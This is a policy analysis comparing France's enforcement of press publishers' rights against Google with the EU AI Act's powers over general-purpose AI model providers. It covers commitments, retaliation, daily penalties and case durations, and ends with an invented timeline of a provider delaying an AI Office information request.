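Vaguer promises can cover events nobody foresaw. Bard did not exist when Google offered its commitments, yet the Autorité could rely on the general promise to negotiate transparently. Mendola, Marchisotti and Dagnino consider this part of the decision strained because the commitment limited the talks to existing services unless one side asked for more. But they concede that publishers could ask only if Google told them where it was using their articles. No court has tested the point because Google settled.

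A regulator can accept both kinds of promise as long as the most important ones are easy to check. A company and its regulator could argue for years over whether the company has kept a promise to "reduce the risk of cyberattacks." They would have little to argue about if the company had promised to "run these 12 tests before each release and send the results within ten days," although the 12 tests may turn out to be the wrong ones.

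artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75b* adds a useful safeguard for AI systems. The Office must reject inadequate commitments in a reasoned decision, which makes it harder to accept a weak promise just to close a file.

### Forbid linking and retaliation

In 2020, Google tied payment for press extracts to its Showcase service, and in 2023 publishers could keep their content out of Bard only by leaving Google's search engine. The AI Act requires providers to respect an opt-out but does not forbid them from disadvantaging publishers in other services for opting out. The Code of Practice only encourages signatories that run a search engine to make sure that opting out of training does not harm a site's indexing.

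A general ban on penalizing publishers that refuse might do little, because many AI companies have nothing to take away from them. Where a company has the power to do so, competition law already applies. But the Commission opened its competition case on AI Overviews in December 2025, and publishers are still waiting for the outcome. By contrast, the Autorité punished the link between Bard and search within eight months of opening its case, because Google had already promised to keep such matters separate.

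A narrower rule would avoid most of the objection. It could cover only providers that also control a service rightholders depend on, and bar those providers from treating rightholders worse on that service for refusing AI training. The Autorité de la concurrence said in 2024 that it would pay particular attention to whether Google's opt-outs work. Even with such a rule, someone would still need to check this, as the TF1 test showed.

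Retaliation is a greater risk for companies that build products on another company's model. They can complain to the AI Office, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves. The Office keeps complaints confidential, but a model provider with few customers of a certain kind might guess who complained and could retaliate by raising prices or offering worse service. The Act's duties for model providers include no explicit ban on such retaliation.

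The French evidence about bans on retaliation is encouraging but limited. Google promised not to let the talks affect how it ranked publishers, and the Autorité found no breach. That could mean the ban worked, or that Google's rankings were too hard to check. For months, Accuracy, the monitoring trustee, had to rely on Google's description of its own safeguards.

### Make delay cost money every day

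In 2021 the Autorité threatened Google with a daily penalty of 300,000 euros for each complainant, but it set none in 2024. Under the AI Act, a company can face daily penalties for a product it builds on a model but apparently not for the model itself.

| Power of the AI Office or Commission | Models | AI systems under the Office's direct supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty | Mentioned, but no power set out | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
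| Entry to business premises | No | Yes |
| Order to keep data | No | Yes |
| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Not listed | Yes |
| Recovery of supervision costs | No | Yes, in cases of non-compliance |

The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, so delay does cost a model provider money. But the provider pays much later and doesn't know how much each extra month will add. As in the earlier calculation about delay, a distant, uncertain cost deters less than one that starts right away.

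Daily penalties suit some duties better than others. If the Commission asks for a document, anybody can tell whether it has arrived. If the Commission demands "adequate" protection against theft, a provider could run up penalties for months while both sides argue in good faith about what "adequate" means. The French penalty avoided this problem because Google had a specific task, making a new offer with certain estimates within two months. Daily penalties might also push a company to rush a safety test that needs more time.

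So the lesson holds for information, access and published summaries, but much less for the quality of a provider's safety work. Even where it does hold, for AI systems the Office must first adopt a decision that imposes the penalty and sets its starting date.

### One enforcer or 27

National enforcement produced the most active regulator, in France, but also the longest gaps in protection for publishers. Within five months of the first complaint, France ordered Google to negotiate, four years after Germany's competition authority had declined to act on a similar policy. Publishers in countries that transposed the directive late got nothing from it in the meantime.

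The AI Act makes the Commission the only supervisor of model providers. Christoph, in Lawfare, sees this as an advantage because the EU's data protection law has suffered from having 27 authorities with uneven budgets and different readings of the same rules. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), researchers describe the AI Board's role as limited to advice and coordination. Under Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider, but only to help with their own tasks. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's reply.

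The French experience shows the weakness of having a single enforcer. If the Bundeskartellamt had been the only authority able to act in 2019, Google's free-licence policy might have stood. Under the AI Act, nobody can take over if the Commission hesitates, whether because of its small staff, American trade threats or a wish to keep talks friendly.

Having 27 national authorities each regulate AI models would still be a poor answer. A provider sells the same model in Lisbon and Helsinki, so each authority would repeat the same tests, and the EU can hardly find enough specialists for one team. National regulators could learn something useful about the press because its markets differ by country. It would be better to keep testing central and require the Commission to answer a national authority's request by a set date and give reasons, so that any refusal is at least on record.

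### Where the comparison breaks

Newspapers could see every day what Google was doing to them, and they had unions with lawyers. SEPM complained three weeks after the French right took effect. By contrast, people whom an AI model might harm usually don't know they are at risk, and most will never be harmed.

Under the AI Act, only companies that build on a model can formally complain about its provider's breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but excludes those articles. A newspaper whose opt-out a provider ignored therefore has no formal way to complain unless it has built its own product on the model.

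The AI Act has partial substitutes for complainants like the press publishers. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and employees can report their company anonymously. The scientists and employees may know more about AI companies than any publisher knew about Google. But they have less reason to persist than a business that loses money each month, and an employee may risk their career. The difference from the publishers' case is not complete, because AI accidents also have identifiable victims once they happen, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

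Publishers can usually recover overdue payments. Google's commitments covered past years, so a publisher could receive in 2024 what it should have received in 2022. Back payments do come too late for a paper that has closed, and the Autorité de la concurrence noted that French press revenues fell by 12.4 percent between 2017 and 2021. But no later payment can undo the harm to patients when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers.

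An AI regulator has more reason to act early on incomplete evidence than France had with Google. France took almost five months to issue its order, and some AI companies would replace the model in question in that time. The Commission can order interim measures against a model provider before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look suggests a breach. Acting early also means making more mistakes, which harm the provider and customers who lose a harmless product.

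A regulator can also set a price between two offers, but many safety measures can't be split that way. If a publisher asks for 4 million euros and a platform offers 2 million, a regulator can choose 3 million and both sides will probably survive. But if an AI model can help attackers in two ways and its provider blocks only one, attackers will use the other. The bargaining model that explains press payments is of little use in such a case.

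Some safety questions do allow a compromise. A provider and the AI Office can bargain over how long to test, how many outside experts to admit or how many customers to serve at first. But it is hard to tell how much safety a concession gives up. A publisher that accepts 3 million instead of 4 million has given up exactly 1 million, but if testing stops after five weeks, nobody knows whether a sixth would have found a flaw that the first five missed.

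The Autorité could order Google to negotiate only because Google was probably dominant, whereas the AI Act covers providers of any size that place a general-purpose model on the EU market.

### Do rules set in advance shorten disputes?

The AI Office thus avoids a long argument about markets and dominance. The Digital Markets Act also removes the need for one, by imposing fixed duties on large platforms that the Commission has named in advance as "gatekeepers". The Commission's first decisions against Google under that law are a test of how much time this saves.

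The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two decisions on 23 July. The Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services, such as shopping and hotel listings, in search results, and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside Google Play. Google had 60 days to comply.

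The Commission had to show only that Google ranked a separate service of its own more favourably than similar services from others, not that this caused harm. PPC Land reports that, in the search decision, the Commission considered that it had no duty to examine the effects of the breach.

The case still took 28 months. The table counts from the complaint or the opening of each case to the decision.

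| Case | Start | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| French order to negotiate | November 2019 | April 2020 | Under 5 months |
| French fine for disobeying the order | August 2020 | July 2021 | About 10 months |
| French fine for broken commitments | July 2023 | March 2024 | About 8 months |
| Google Search, Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months |

By these figures, the case under the Digital Markets Act, whose rules were set in advance, was the slowest, but the comparison is unfair. France's two fines enforced duties already imposed on Google by name, while the Commission was applying a general rule to nine Google services for the first time. Google also shortened the 2023 French case by settling.

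A better comparison is the Commission's case on Google's Android phone software, which it brought under ordinary competition law. The Commission opened formal proceedings in April 2015 and fined Google in July 2018, 39 months later. The final appeal ended on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about 4.1 billion euros (*Google Android*, 2026). The search decision took 28 months, 11 fewer than the Android decision. That is a modest gain, and the two cases differ in many ways. The 28 months also exclude any appeal.

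After the rules removed one argument, Google made others. It argued that its boxes for shopping or sports results were part of the search engine, not separate services, because a search engine may give direct answers as well as links. It also argued that another company's service was "similar" only if users treated it as an alternative. The Commission rejected both arguments in a 153-page decision.

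AI providers will probably dispute the AI Act's wording in the same way. "Adequate" cybersecurity and a "sufficiently detailed" summary are at least as open to interpretation as "similar" services. The first formal case is therefore likely to be slow, but later ones should be faster if the Commission uses it to specify what the words require. The two French cases that enforced duties already spelled out for Google each took less than a year.

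The search decision also shows that a finding of non-compliance settles little about how the company will comply. CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), a joint statement by industry groups, welcomed the legal clarity but said practical compliance remained unresolved. The signatories feared that Google's proposed changes would favour booking and comparison sites over companies that sell directly. The Commission spoke of "substantial progress" on the day it imposed the fine, although its decision records that Google had not changed the measures in force since March 2024. The two statements are compatible because Google was testing changes it had not yet adopted.

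The fine was 0.13 percent of Alphabet's 2025 turnover, a slightly larger share than the French fine of 2024. If Google fails to comply, the Commission can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, but only after adopting another decision.

### A late and vague answer, step by step

Suppose a provider with a turnover of 10 billion euros sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the AI Office wants to know whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. The case and its dates are invented, but the powers are those in force in December 2026.

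1. On 1 February 2027 the Commission requests the results of the provider's cyberattack tests and a list of serious incidents by 1 March. The request states its purpose and warns of fines.
2. On 1 March nothing arrives. The provider could have asked for more time, but only with reasons and before the deadline. It has now failed to comply with the request, yet nothing happens automatically. No daily sum begins to run, and the model stays on sale.
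3. On 29 March the provider's lawyers send 200 pages about its safety policy. The pages contain no test results and describe incidents as "rare". The provider is responsible for the answer even though its lawyers sent it. The Commission now has two grounds for a fine, since the answer was late and is incomplete.
4. In April the Office offers a dialogue, which the law permits but does not require. The provider promises the results "shortly". Six weeks pass.
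5. In June the Commission consults the AI Board and demands access to the model so that experts can test it. It can do so because the information it received was insufficient. It sets a deadline for access and can require the same level of access that employees have.
6. In July the Commission opens proceedings, and on 1 September it sends preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the file.
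7. On 1 December the Commission fines the provider for its answer to the February request. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The whole case takes ten months, about as long as the French case that led to the 2021 fine and much less than the Digital Markets Act case, which took 28 months. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's turnover, or 300 million euros. Lawfare gives a 1 percent limit for poor answers, but Article 101 sets the same 3 percent maximum for every breach by a model provider. A fine at the same share of turnover as Google's in 2024 would be about 9 million euros, less than eight hours of the provider's sales.

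If the request had concerned a chatbot that the provider built on its own model, the Office could have turned it into a binding decision and added a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about 1.4 million euros. At that rate, the provider would have owed more than the 9 million euros after a week. The penalty would also have required a decision, but the Office could have taken it in March instead of waiting for the end of a fine procedure.

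The Commission could have intervened faster if the April dialogue had revealed that criminals were already using the model to break into hospitals. It could then have immediately ordered the provider to keep the model off the market. Such an order requires signs of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, which a vague letter would hardly provide. A provider that says little therefore also withholds the evidence that would justify an urgent order. The Office's best response would be to demand access in March, as soon as the answer proved incomplete, rather than wait until June. By December the provider may have replaced the model with a stronger one, and the Office would have to start its tests again.
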